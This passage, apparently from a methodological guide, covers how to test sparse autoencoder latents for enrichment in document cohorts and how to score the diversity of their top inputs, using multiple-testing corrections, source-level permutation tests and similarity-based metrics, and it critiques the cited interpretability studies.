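The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives a limit of 0.05/65,536, or about 0.00000076. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. A latent's top 50 needs at least 13 court opinions or 42 news articles to pass. The court latent passes easily, but the news latent falls just short with 40 news articles.

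The news latent can still be strong evidence, depending on how many latents the researcher searched to find it. If the researcher had picked it in advance and tested it only for news, a p-value of 0.000011 would be convincing. If the researcher had searched all 16,384 latents for the one with the most news articles, chance alone would produce a latent with 40 or more in about one SAE out of six, assuming the latents were independent.

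False-discovery-rate correction is more lenient. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher declares significant. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts all $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the rate the researcher is willing to accept. Every test up to that rank counts as significant. With $q = 0.05$, the news latent passes if at least 15 of the 65,536 p-values, including its own, are as small as 0.000011. In an SAE with many latents related to document type, it almost certainly would.

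Bonferroni is better for a claim about one particular latent, and Benjamini–Hochberg for a catalogue of thousands in which a few errors do little harm. But the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does not cover every kind of dependence between tests. *PlantGSAD*, a database of plant gene sets with its own enrichment tool, offers both corrections and Yekutieli's stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg, whose guarantee holds under any dependence. With 65,536 tests, Yekutieli's limits are about 12 times lower than Benjamini–Hochberg's, and the news latent would pass only if about 175 p-values were as small as its own.

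Whichever correction a researcher uses, $m$ has to include every test that could have produced a reported result. Trying five values of $k$ and two pooling rules turns 65,536 tests into 655,360, although many are near-duplicates. The simplest policy is to fix one $k$ and one pooling rule before looking at the results and use the others only as checks.

### Testing latents together with knockoffs

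The tests so far treat each latent separately. If two latents fire on almost the same documents, both will be enriched for the same cohort, even if one adds no information beyond the other. Model-X knockoffs can test many latents together while controlling the false discovery rate.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), Enkhbayar applied the method to a small language model, Pythia-70M, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each with a positive or negative label. The method first creates a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of each latent. The copies are meant to have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but the procedure that generates them never uses the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the originals and copies together. The score of latent $j$ is

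$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the latent and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ its weight on the copy.

If a latent adds no information about the label, it is interchangeable with its copy, and its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive scores are flukes. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

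$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 of 512 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or below. To apply the method to cohorts, a researcher would replace the positive and negative labels with cohort membership. The test would then use every input, not just the top set.

Enkhbayar's conclusions go further than the method allows. He suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the method only limits the average share of false positives over many repetitions, and the share in any one set of discoveries can be higher. He also concludes that about 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal, but a latent that does carry one can fail the test because another latent carries the same information, or because 4,096 sentences are too few to detect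 a weak effect.

The guarantee also depends on how closely the copies resemble the originals. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, whereas SAE activations are never negative and are often zero. One of the highest-scoring latents was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, a pattern that a normal distribution can't reproduce well. To keep the calculation stable, he tested only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents, which excludes most latents for rare concepts.

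### When inputs share a source

All the p-values above for the court and news latents assume that documents are independent. Suppose instead that the pool consists of 1,000 sources with ten documents each, and that 50 of these sources are case files containing only court opinions. Suppose also that the court latent's 30 opinions are the complete contents of three case files, and that its other 20 documents come from 20 different sources. Documents in a case file share names, facts and often whole paragraphs, so if one activates a latent strongly, the others probably will too.

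If we count each source once, case files make up 3 of the 23 sources in the top set (13%) and 50 of the 1,000 sources overall (5%). The enrichment ratio then falls from 12 to about 2.6 and the p-value rises to about 0.1, so the enrichment could easily be due to chance.

Goeman and Bühlmann describe the same problem in gene studies. The standard test treats genes as independent, but many are correlated, so its p-values can be "wildly anti-conservative", meaning far too small. They discuss, as one alternative, shuffling the labels of the people in the study, which preserves those correlations.

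For documents, the equivalent is to shuffle cohort labels between sources:

1. Count the court opinions in the latent's top set.
2. Reassign the cohort labels at random among the sources, giving all documents from one source the same label.
3. Count the documents labelled "court opinion" in the top set again. The ranking itself does not change, so this step is quick.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a count at least as high as the original, after adding one to both the number of such shuffles and the total.

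In the example, a shuffle almost never reaches 30 unless it assigns the label "court opinion" to all three sources that dominate the top set. The probability of that assignment is about 0.00012.

| What the test counts | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, treated as independent | 30 of 50 | $7 \times 10^{-27}$ |
| Documents, with labels shuffled by source | 30 of 50 | 0.00012 |
| Sources, each counted once | 3 of 23 | 0.10 |

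The two lower p-values differ because the shuffling test gives more weight to sources that contribute many documents, while the source count treats a source with ten top documents the same as a source with one. Both tests are legitimate, but the researcher should choose between them in advance. Both p-values are far above the Bonferroni limit. Among 16,384 latents with top sets like this one, about two would have a shuffled p-value of 0.00012 or lower for court opinions by chance.

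With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, and reaching the Bonferroni limit would take about 1.3 million shuffles. It takes less computation to apply each shuffle to all latents and cohorts at once, record the smallest hypergeometric p-value across them, and compare the real p-values with those minimums. This corrects for the number of tests and for overlap between latents, and a thousand shuffles are usually enough.

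The ratio can be misleading when sources differ in size. If the 500 opinions came from 50 case files and every other document had its own source, case files would be only 0.5% of the sources, and 3 out of 23 would give a ratio of about 25. That ratio would be inflated because a file with ten documents has ten chances to enter the top set. Keeping one randomly chosen document per source before ranking removes this advantage.

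Shared sources can also affect the comparison group. In the protein study, the researchers merged overlapping segments that switch genes on or off, but did not merge overlapping inactive segments. Overlapping segments share part of their sequence, so the inactive group contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

Another safeguard is to search for enriched latents in one part of the data and test only the most promising ones in the held-out rest. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to evaluate them. The second step needs only a mild correction because it involves few tests. With 20 candidates, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0025. If 20 of the news latent's top 25 texts in a held-out half of the pool were news articles, its p-value of 0.002 would pass.

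The split has to put all texts from the same source in the same half. If five opinions from a case file were in the first half and five in the second, a latent that responds to the names in that case would pass the test in both halves. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, divided hospital records by patient, which prevents this overlap.

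### Significance and specificity

A small p-value means chance is a poor explanation for the count, but it doesn't show that the latent is specific to the cohort, because p-values also depend on how much data there is. If 30 of a latent's top 50 documents are news articles, the enrichment ratio is 1.2 and the p-value is about 0.1. If 300 of its top 500 are news articles, the ratio is still 1.2, but the p-value is about 0.000003.

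The clinical study by Yeo and colleagues shows that significance and specificity can differ greatly. They trained SAEs on models that predict intensive-care patients' outcomes from the first 48 hours of records. Their main example covers 28,626 episodes of care, 14.1% of which ended in death. Of the SAE's 1,280 latents, 479 were active in more than 1% of the episodes. For each of these, they calculated the odds ratio for death, comparing episodes where the latent was active with those where it was inactive, and called the ratio significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded 1.

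By this standard, 385 of the 479 latents (80%) were significantly associated with death or survival. Of these, 223 had a higher death rate when the latent was active and 162 had a lower one. The researchers do not mention correcting for multiple tests, but chance would produce only about 24 significant latents, so the lack of a correction can hardly explain the result. The standard formula treats every episode as independent, so repeated stays by the same patient could make the confidence intervals too narrow.

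Even if all 385 associations are real, many could be slight. Suppose a latent is active in 3,000 episodes and 16% of them end in death, compared with 13.9% of the others. The odds ratio is 1.18, with a confidence interval from about 1.07 to 1.31, so the latent counts as significant. But the patient survives in 84% of the episodes where it is active, so "death" would be a poor label for it.

Even the latents most strongly associated with death activate in many patients who survived. The highest odds ratio among the examples that Yeo and colleagues describe in detail is 6.63, for a latent labelled "Vasopressor-Dependent Hyperlactatemia", a form of circulatory shock. If about 14% of the other patients died, this odds ratio means that roughly half of those who activated the latent died.

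The association also does not identify the concept. Latents labelled as severe acidosis, acute kidney injury and respiratory failure have odds ratios of 5.50, 5.09 and 4.85, so a test for enrichment in deaths would barely distinguish them. Conversely, two latents whose labels mention mechanical ventilation have opposite associations. The one for ventilation with respiratory failure has an odds ratio of 4.85, and the one for effective ventilation with adequate oxygen has an odds ratio of 0.16.

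Significant results were even more common in the single-cell study *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, which used Fisher's exact test with Benjamini–Hochberg correction to test latents for association with 56 cell types. At layer 7 of the scGPT model, 2,028 of 2,048 latents (99.0%) were enriched for at least one type.

This is a lenient standard, because a latent has 56 chances to meet it and counts equally whether it is enriched for one cell type or thirty. In the same study's test of each latent's top 20 genes, only 32.4% of the latents at that layer had a significant match. The 99% figure is also hard to assess because Fisher's test needs counts, and the study's author describes computing average activations but does not explain how he converted them to counts. He does not describe repeating the test by donor, although cells from the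 same person are unlikely to be independent.

Requiring a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance avoids some of these problems. In *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features*, a latent had to pass a false discovery rate of 0.001, have an odds ratio above 2 and fire in at least 5% of the sequences in the group of interest. The researchers also discarded latents that peaked within two positions of a segment's edge in at least half of their firings, since these probably responded to where the segment had been cut. The hypothetical hospital latent, with an odds ratio of 1.18, would fail the odds ratio requirement however many patients the study included.

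## How representative diversity is scored

Representative diversity measures the difference between a latent whose 30 top court opinions come from three case files and one whose top 30 come from thirty. The enrichment ratio is the same in both cases. The diversity score depends on which inputs represent the latent and how the researcher compares them.

### Choosing the representatives

The simplest way to pick the set is to take the top $k$ inputs. A researcher can also take only the input with the highest activation from each source, sample inputs from several activation levels, or group the inputs by content and take the most central one from each group.

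This choice can change the score greatly. Suppose the court latent's three case files take ranks 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30, and the 20 documents from other sources take ranks 31–50. Suppose also two documents from the same file have a similarity of 0.9 and any other two 0.1. Diversity in the table is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs.

| Representatives | Number | Distinct sources | Diversity |
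|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Top 50 | 50 | 23 | 0.81 |
| Every fifth document in the top 50 | 10 | 7 | 0.85 |
| Strongest document from each of the first 10 sources | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Centre of each group of similar documents | 23 | 23 | 0.90 |

Taking one document per source, or one per group, removes near-duplicates before scoring, which raises the diversity score. If the grouping puts any two documents with a similarity above 0.5 in the same group, no two group centres can be more than 0.5 similar, so their diversity can't fall below 0.5. Taking one document per source also makes the number of sources uninformative, because it always equals the number of representatives. Both rules are good for choosing examples for a person to read, but the plain top $k$ or a sample across activation levels is better for measuring diversity.

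Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sample across activation levels, but only within the strongest 1% of text excerpts. They divide that 1% into 1,000 equal parts and take one excerpt from each. With a pool of ten million excerpts, they would take one in every hundred of the top 100,000. Simply taking the top 1,000 would reach only a hundredth as far down the ranking.

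They also tried wider ranges on neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. Their method generates five descriptions per neuron and scores each by how often texts written to match it activate the neuron more strongly than ordinary texts do, so 0.5 is chance. With excerpts from the top quarter of the ranking, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, the same as with the top 1%. With excerpts from the bottom quarter, the best description averaged 0.69, only slightly above the 0.65 for descriptions taken from other neurons.

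### Counting sources

The court latent's top 50 documents have 23 distinct sources, but that number overstates their variety because three of the sources supply 60% of the documents. An effective number corrects for this. It is the number of equally common sources that would give the same concentration as the observed, unequal ones. If source $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the representatives, two standard versions are

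$$N_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N_1 = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

$N_2$ is the inverse Simpson number. The sum in its denominator is the probability that two representatives drawn at random with replacement come from the same source. The three case files each have a share of 0.2 and the 20 other sources each have a share of 0.02, so the sum is $3 \times 0.04 + 20 \times 0.0004 = 0.128$, and $N_2$ is about 7.8. The participation ratio, used earlier to choose a cutoff, is the same formula with each gene's share of the total squared activation in place of $p_i$.

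$N_1$ is the exponential of the entropy, and entropy is the average of $-\ln p_i$ over the representatives. Here the entropy is $0.6 \times 1.609 + 0.4 \times 3.912 = 2.53$, so $N_1$ is about 12.6.

The distinct count, $N_1$ and $N_2$ all equal 1 if one source supplies every document, and 50 if each of the 50 documents has its own source. Otherwise, they differ in how much weight they give rare sources. If 49 documents came from one case file and one came from another, the distinct count would be 2, $N_1$ about 1.10 and $N_2$ about 1.04. That one document doubles the distinct count but barely changes $N_2$, so $N_2$ is better for detecting a top set that a few sources dominate.

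These numbers are hard to interpret without the values a random selection would give. In a pool of 1,000 sources with ten documents each, 50 random documents would come from about 49 distinct sources and have an $N_2$ of about 48, so 7.8 is very low. If the "source" is the document type instead, the whole pool has an $N_2$ of only 2.7, because half of it is news. A top set with 30 court opinions, 11 news articles, 6 forum posts and 3 medical abstracts would have an $N_2$ of 2.3, barely below the pool's.

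Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IRDS*, use $N_1$ to check how widely a selection of maths problems spreads over 256 groups of related SAE latents. For the language model Qwen3-4B, their selection covered an effective 128.7 groups, only about nine more than the 119.9 that a random selection of the same size covered. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, their selection covered 119.5 groups, slightly fewer than the random selection's 122.1.

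### Comparing content

Source counts can't detect repeated content. If ten websites publish the same news agency story, they count as ten sources. Comparing embeddings avoids this problem. An encoder, usually a separate model, turns each of the $m$ representatives into a vector $e_i$, and a working definition of diversity is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The cosine similarity $\cos(e_i, e_j)$ is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Representative diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all $m(m-1)/2$ pairs.

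An average hides how the representatives are arranged. Ten sentences might form two groups of five, with five about a football club called Ajax and five about a ship of that name. Suppose two sentences from the same group have a similarity of 0.9 and two from different groups have a similarity of 0.1. There are 20 pairs within the groups and 25 between them, so the average is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.9 + 25 \times 0.1}{45} = 0.456$$

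Ten sentences in one loose group, with a similarity of 0.456 between every pair, have the same average similarity. $D$ is 0.544 in both cases, although the first latent seems to respond to two narrow subjects and the second to one broad subject.

Some algebra shows that this is a general limitation. Scale every embedding to length 1 and let $\bar e$ be the average of the embeddings. Multiplying out the squared length of their sum gives $m$ plus twice the sum of all the pair similarities, so the average similarity is

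$$\bar s = \frac{m\,\|\bar e\|^2 - 1}{m-1}$$

For a given $m$, the score therefore depends only on the length of the average embedding. In both examples, $\|\bar e\|^2$ is 0.51. The formula also makes $D$ quick to compute for large sets because it avoids comparing every pair.

Reporting the standard deviation of the pair similarities along with their average distinguishes the two cases, because it is about 0.40 for the two groups and zero for the loose group. A histogram is even better, since two narrow subjects would produce one peak near 0.9 and another near 0.1.

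A rare second subject also has little effect on the average. If nine sentences are about the football club and one is about the ship, the average similarity is 0.74 and $D$ is 0.26. This is only slightly above the $D$ of 0.10 for ten football sentences, and a single subject with somewhat more varied sentences would also give 0.26.

### Counting clusters

Clustering finds groups directly, for example by linking any two representatives whose similarity is above a threshold and counting the linked groups. The football and ship sentences form two clusters at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. The loose group forms one cluster if the threshold is below 0.456 and ten if it is above. A count that stays the same over a wide range of thresholds is good evidence of real groups, which is a reason to compute it at several thresholds.

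A cluster count has the same weakness as a count of distinct sources, because a cluster with one member counts as much as a cluster with nine. The effective numbers correct for this here too. Nine football sentences and one ship sentence form two clusters, but $N_2$ is 1.22.

Other clustering methods need the researcher to fix the number of clusters in advance, so the count itself carries no information. Kopf and colleagues take this approach in their method, PRISM. After choosing 1,000 excerpts for a neuron or latent, PRISM works as follows:

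1. A sentence encoder turns each excerpt into an embedding.
2. The k-means algorithm divides the embeddings into five clusters.
3. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster and writes a short description of what they share.
4. The encoder embeds the five descriptions, and the score is their average pairwise cosine similarity.

A low score means the descriptions differ, which suggests that the unit responds to more than one concept. The name "polysemanticity score" is confusing, because a higher value means less polysemanticity. Kopf and colleagues themselves reverse the scale in one passage, where they describe the score as low when the clusters are similar.

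Comparing descriptions instead of excerpts makes the score more sensitive to a rare second subject, because each description counts equally, however few excerpts its cluster contains. One neuron in GPT-2 XL had earlier been labeled "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

But the score is still an average, and it also depends on where k-means draws the cluster boundaries. If a latent responds to exactly two subjects, k-means has to split at least one of them to fill five clusters. Suppose descriptions of the same subject have a similarity of 0.9 and descriptions of different subjects have a similarity of 0.1. Then the same latent responses score 0.42 if the subjects are split into two and three clusters, and 0.58 if they are split into one and four.

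The descriptions also have to be accurate, and for SAE latents they mostly were not. On the test where 0.5 is chance, the best of five descriptions averaged 0.57 for latents in a GPT-2 Small SAE and 0.54 for latents in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The averages over all five descriptions were 0.51 and 0.43, respectively. Gemma Scope latents had the most similar descriptions of any units tested. This would normally suggest that the latents are monosemantic, but the descriptions were so poor that their similarity may come more from how Gemini writes than from the latents.

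PRISM's sampling may be part of the problem. It ranks 512-token excerpts by mean activation, which favours latents that are active throughout a text. A latent that fires in fewer than 1% of excerpts would not fill the top 1%.

Results for neurons in GPT-2 XL were better, but the headline score of 0.85 is the best of five attempts, and even the best of five descriptions taken from other neurons scored 0.65. An earlier method scored 0.64 with only one description per neuron, so its fair comparison is with PRISM's average of 0.65.

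Kopf and colleagues also checked the polysemanticity score by computing it for five randomly chosen descriptions. In most models, the real descriptions of a unit were clearly more similar to each other than the random ones were, but in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct they often were not. The researchers conclude that this model's neurons probably respond to more diverse inputs. However, the average description for the model scored only 0.52, close to chance, so inaccurate descriptions would explain the result just as well.

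One of the researchers checked the scores against human judgement for only six units, labelling each unit's clusters and rating how mixed the unit seemed. The ratings correlated highly with the scores. PRISM is also slow, taking about nine minutes per unit on one high-end graphics processor, so an SAE with 16,384 latents would take about 102 days.

### The MonoSemanticity score

Some scores measure coherence, the opposite of diversity. The best known is the MonoSemanticity score (MS) from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They argue that no fixed number of top images suits every latent, because some latents are much more specialised than others. MS therefore uses all the images in a collection, weighted by activation.

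First, the researchers rescale each latent's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$ and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

A pair of images counts fully if both activate the latent at its maximum, and not at all if either has a rescaled activation of zero. If only two images activate a latent and their similarity is 0.9, the score is 0.9.

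Weak activations can still dominate the score if there are enough of them. For example, adding 100 images with a rescaled activation of 0.1 creates new pairs with a combined weight of 69.5, while the pair formed by the two strong images has a weight of 1. If every new pair has a similarity of 0.1, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.11, although the latent's strongest images have not changed.

Pach and colleagues found a gap between the scores of SAE latents and those of the original model's neurons. They studied CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and used a different image model, DINOv2, as the encoder. According to the preprint of their paper, CLIP's neurons averaged 0.0135 in all five layers tested, with almost no variation between neurons. An ordinary neuron has some activation on nearly every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of all image pairs. SAE latents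 avoid this effect because they are zero on most images, which probably explains part of the gap. The gap therefore isn't a measure of how similar a neuron's strongest images are.

At the other extreme, a latent that is active on only two images has one pair to average, so two copies of the same photograph would give it a perfect score. The highest-scoring latent in each of the widest SAEs that Pach and colleagues tested on CLIP had an MS of 1.00, and it would be useful to know how many images activated each of these latents.

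To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 strongest images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They asked 1,000 questions and took the majority of three answers to each. People agreed with MS on 82.8% of the questions, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 56.6% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

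The overall figure assumes that all differences between 0 and 0.9 are equally common, but in practice small differences are more common. For one of the SAEs in the study, scores averaged 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so two latents picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2. MS is therefore more reliable for separating very coherent latents from very mixed ones than for ranking those in between.

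### How the encoder changes the score

The value of MS depends heavily on the encoder. The same CLIP neurons, with the same activations, averaged 0.0135 with DINOv2 as the encoder but about 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP.

Some encoders place all images in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity between images in a standard collection and found 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2, another image-and-text model, and 0.07 for DINOv3. A score of 0.5 would therefore be about average with CLIP but high with DINOv3.

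Shuffling the embeddings gives a suitable null. *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how image models lose earlier knowledge during further training, keeps each latent's activations fixed, reassigns the embeddings to images at random, and computes MS again. The set of embeddings stays the same, so any anisotropy remains, but the shuffle breaks the link between an image's content and its activation. Averaged over many shuffles, the shuffled MS equals the average similarity of all image pairs, because every pair of embeddings is equally likely to land on any pair of images.

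This average can serve as a base rate. If $\bar s_0$ is the shuffled score, a working definition of the corrected score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{MS} - \bar s_0}{1 - \bar s_0}$$

The corrected score has the same form as the corrected enrichment score, with 0 for chance and 1 for the maximum. In one of the SAEs in the CLIP study, latents averaged 0.23 before correction with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.62 with CLIP. With the raw neurons' averages as estimates of $\bar s_0$, the corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.27, so most of the difference between the encoders disappears.

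In the one configuration that Filus and colleagues tested, the latents scored substantially higher than the shuffled baseline, which was low and stable. The test included only latents that exceeded their own mean activation on at least 5% of the training images, so it did not cover latents for rarer concepts.

The test was also easy to pass, because the encoder was the same image model whose activations the SAE had learned to reconstruct. Images that activate a latent share a direction in that model's activation space, so they are likely to be closer together there than average. Even a latent with no recognisable meaning could therefore beat the baseline. An independent encoder, such as DINOv2 for an SAE trained on CLIP, makes the test harder to pass.

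A latent can score above the baseline and still respond to more than one concept. In the football and ship example, the average similarity was 0.456. If unrelated sentences had a similarity of 0.1, that would be far above chance, even though the latent responds to two subjects.

MS could also become less useful as a check if researchers start training SAEs to raise it, since those SAEs would need to be evaluated with a different score. *MonoLoss* (2026) proposes a training objective for monosemanticity on the grounds that the usual SAE objectives promote it only indirectly.

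### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński avoid a separate encoder by describing each image with the SAE's own latents. They count a latent as "on" for an image if its activation is above its average on the training data. Each image $n$ then has a set $B_n$ of latents that are on, and the similarity of two images is

$$T(B_n, B_m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + \alpha\,|B_n \setminus B_m| + \beta\,|B_m \setminus B_n|}$$

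This index comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described the similarity of two objects in terms of the features they share and the features only one of them has. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, which reduces the formula to the number of shared latents divided by the number that are on for at least one of the images. If latents 3, 9, 20 and 41 are on for one image and latents 3, 9 and 57 for another, the images share two of five latents, so their similarity is 0.4.

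A latent's Tversky score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it. The reasoning is that a concept usually comes with a typical context. Images that activate a latent for bird wings should often activate latents for beaks and feathers too, while images that activate a mixed latent should have less in common.

The researchers validated the score mainly by comparing it with embedding-based measures. The rank correlation between the Tversky score and MS was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAE configurations with DINOv3, the encoder least affected by anisotropy, and varied more with CLIP. The Tversky score also had a strong negative correlation, often below −0.9, with how spread out the activating images' embeddings were. The scores therefore measure related things, but the researchers did not test whether people agree with the Tversky score where it differs from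 the embedding-based measures.

Of the two image latents from the first section, the one for islands and musical instruments had a Tversky score of 0.12 and the more varied one had a score of 0.05, while both had an MS of about 0.3. Here the Tversky score matches how most people would compare the two latents.

Using the SAE's own latents removes the dependence on an encoder, but the score then depends on the dictionary, the set of latents that the SAE learned. If a wider SAE splits "beak" into several latents for different kinds of beak, two bird images will share fewer latents and the score for "bird wings" will fall, even though its images are the same. The score is also reliable only if the other latents are meaningful, because two unrelated images could share a latent that itself responds to several concepts.

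Scores from SAEs with different sparsity budgets are also not directly comparable, because the budget changes the lowest possible similarity. The latent under test is on for both images in every pair, so they always share at least one latent. If ten latents are on for each image, the lowest possible similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05. If 64 are on, it is 1/127, or about 0.008.

A latent for a concept that occurs in many settings is also likely to score low. For example, a latent for grass might fire on images of grazing bison, football matches and picnics. It would respond to one concept, but the images would share few other latents.

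### Varied wording and varied meaning

For text, diversity can come from wording or meaning. Li and colleagues show the difference with latents from an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B. The strongest inputs for latent 27000 are the problems "Compute $C(5,1)$", "Compute $C(6,3)$" and "Compute $C(9,8)$", where $C(n,k)$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $n$. These could be counted as three sources, but they differ only in their numbers. Latent 46942 responds to problems about fuel consumption, such as "Karl's car uses a gallon of gas every 35 miles" and "Margie's car can go 32 miles on a gallon of gas".

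A sentence encoder would probably place the inputs for each latent close together because their meaning barely changes, so both latents would have low embedding diversity. Counting shared words separates the latents better, as long as all numbers are treated as the same word. "Compute $C(5,1)$" and "Compute $C(6,3)$" share only "compute" and "C" out of six different words and numbers, for an overlap of 0.33. After replacing every number with the same placeholder, the overlap is 1. The two sentences about cars have an overlap of 0.5 because their wording differs.

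The three problems about choosing $k$ things from $n$ don't show which of their shared features latent 27000 responds to. It could be the mathematical idea, the notation or the word "compute" at the start of a short problem. A problem about choosing three books from a shelf of six would express the same idea in different words, so the latent's activation on it would help distinguish these explanations.

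Sometimes the examples share a property that appears only outside the prose. Latent 7344 responds to problems about hexagonal tiles, regular polygons and packed crates, all of which include a block of code for drawing a diagram. If a researcher embeds only the sentences, the representatives look varied and the latent looks mixed. The encoder should therefore receive the same text as the model.

A diversity score also depends on how much text the researcher embeds. *ContextBench* grades latents by "vocabulary diversity", from those that fire on a single word to those that fire on many related concepts. This grade is based on the tokens that activate the latent, not the passages around them. The "Ajax" latent would be near the bottom of the scale if it fires only on the name, even though its sentences concern three unrelated subjects. Embedding the whole sentence instead of only the activating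 word would raise its measured diversity from almost none to a lot. Researchers should therefore report how much text they embedded along with the score.

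## What the two measures say together

Enrichment and diversity describe the same top set, and together they narrow the possible explanations more than either does alone. Here, high enrichment means at least one cohort is well above its base rate and passes a significance test. High diversity means the representatives are about as varied as a random sample.

If a cohort is highly enriched, a random sample from that cohort is a fairer comparison than one from the whole pool, because documents of one type usually resemble each other more than documents in general do. Suppose random documents from the example pool have an average similarity of 0.1, and random court opinions an average of 0.4. A latent that responds to every kind of court opinion would then have a diversity of about 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the whole pool.

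The two measures often rise and fall together, but one can't replace the other. *Beyond the Hard Budget* tests extra training penalties on image SAEs. For CLIP SAEs with a sparsity budget of 64, one penalty raised the average MonoSemanticity score from 0.464 to 0.505 and the average class purity from 0.150 to 0.207. But the measures ranked the image models differently. With a budget of 32, SAEs for a model trained on labelled images had a lower MonoSemanticity score than those for CLIP (0.346 against 0.498) but a higher class purity (0.244 against 0.220).

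### The four combinations

High enrichment with low diversity may come from a narrow concept, such as the standard heading of a court opinion. It may also come from repeated copies or a single source, as with the court latent whose 30 opinions came from three case files. If the researcher removes copies and keeps one document per source, enrichment from a narrow concept should remain, while enrichment from repetition should mostly disappear.

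Low diversity is also a reason to doubt a broad label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent previously labeled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to match the label did not activate the latent, which instead responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. If it had responded to third-person singular verbs in general, its strongest inputs should have contained many different verbs.

When enrichment and diversity are both high, the latent may respond to one general concept within the cohort, such as legal reasoning, or to several concepts that occur in the same cohort, such as case citations and descriptions of property boundaries.

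Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give a reason why an SAE might combine concepts that occur together. In their simplest example, an SAE has only two latents for three concepts. One latent represents concept 3. The other can represent concept 2 alone or concepts 1 and 2 together, and combining them gives a lower reconstruction error when

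$$p_{12} + p_{123} > p_2 + p_{23}$$

Each $p$ is the probability that exactly those concepts occur in an input. The left side is how often concept 2 occurs with concept 1, and the right side is how often it occurs without concept 1. If property boundaries appear with a citation in 3% of inputs and without one in 1%, the combined latent is favored. The model assumes that concepts are either on or off and have perpendicular directions, so it explains why mixing can happen but doesn't predict how common it is.

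Low enrichment with low diversity suggests that the latent responds to a concept that appears across cohorts, such as a date format used in news articles, forum posts, medical abstracts and court opinions. The latent could also be responding to a standard notice that many websites copy, or the metadata might not record what the inputs have in common. For example, the inputs might all come from websites built with the same software, while the metadata labels only the document type.

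For a date latent, the researcher should embed only the text near the date. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates explanations of latents, uses windows of up to 18 tokens on either side of the strongest activation.

Low enrichment with high diversity is the hardest combination to interpret. The latent may respond to several concepts or to one abstract concept, or its activations may be noise. Even a concrete object can appear in very different inputs. For example, a text can refer to the Golden Gate Bridge only by its "International Orange" paint, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

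Clustering can help here, because a mixed latent's inputs often form a few tight groups, while noise should form none. But inputs that share a single abstract concept can also form groups. A latent for betrayal might have separate groups of inputs about spies, marriages and football transfers.

### Neither measure is necessary or sufficient

High enrichment is neither necessary nor sufficient for a latent to be monosemantic, and neither is low diversity. One counterexample is enough to refute each claim:

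| Claim | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A monosemantic latent must have high enrichment | A latent responds to one date format, which is equally common in every document type. All its enrichment ratios are about 1. |
| A latent with high enrichment must be monosemantic | A latent responds to case citations and property boundaries, and only court opinions in the pool contain either. Opinions reach the maximum ratio of 20, but the latent responds to two concepts. |
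| A monosemantic latent must have low diversity | The Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to passages about engineering, traffic and films. Their embeddings are far apart, but they all mention the bridge. |
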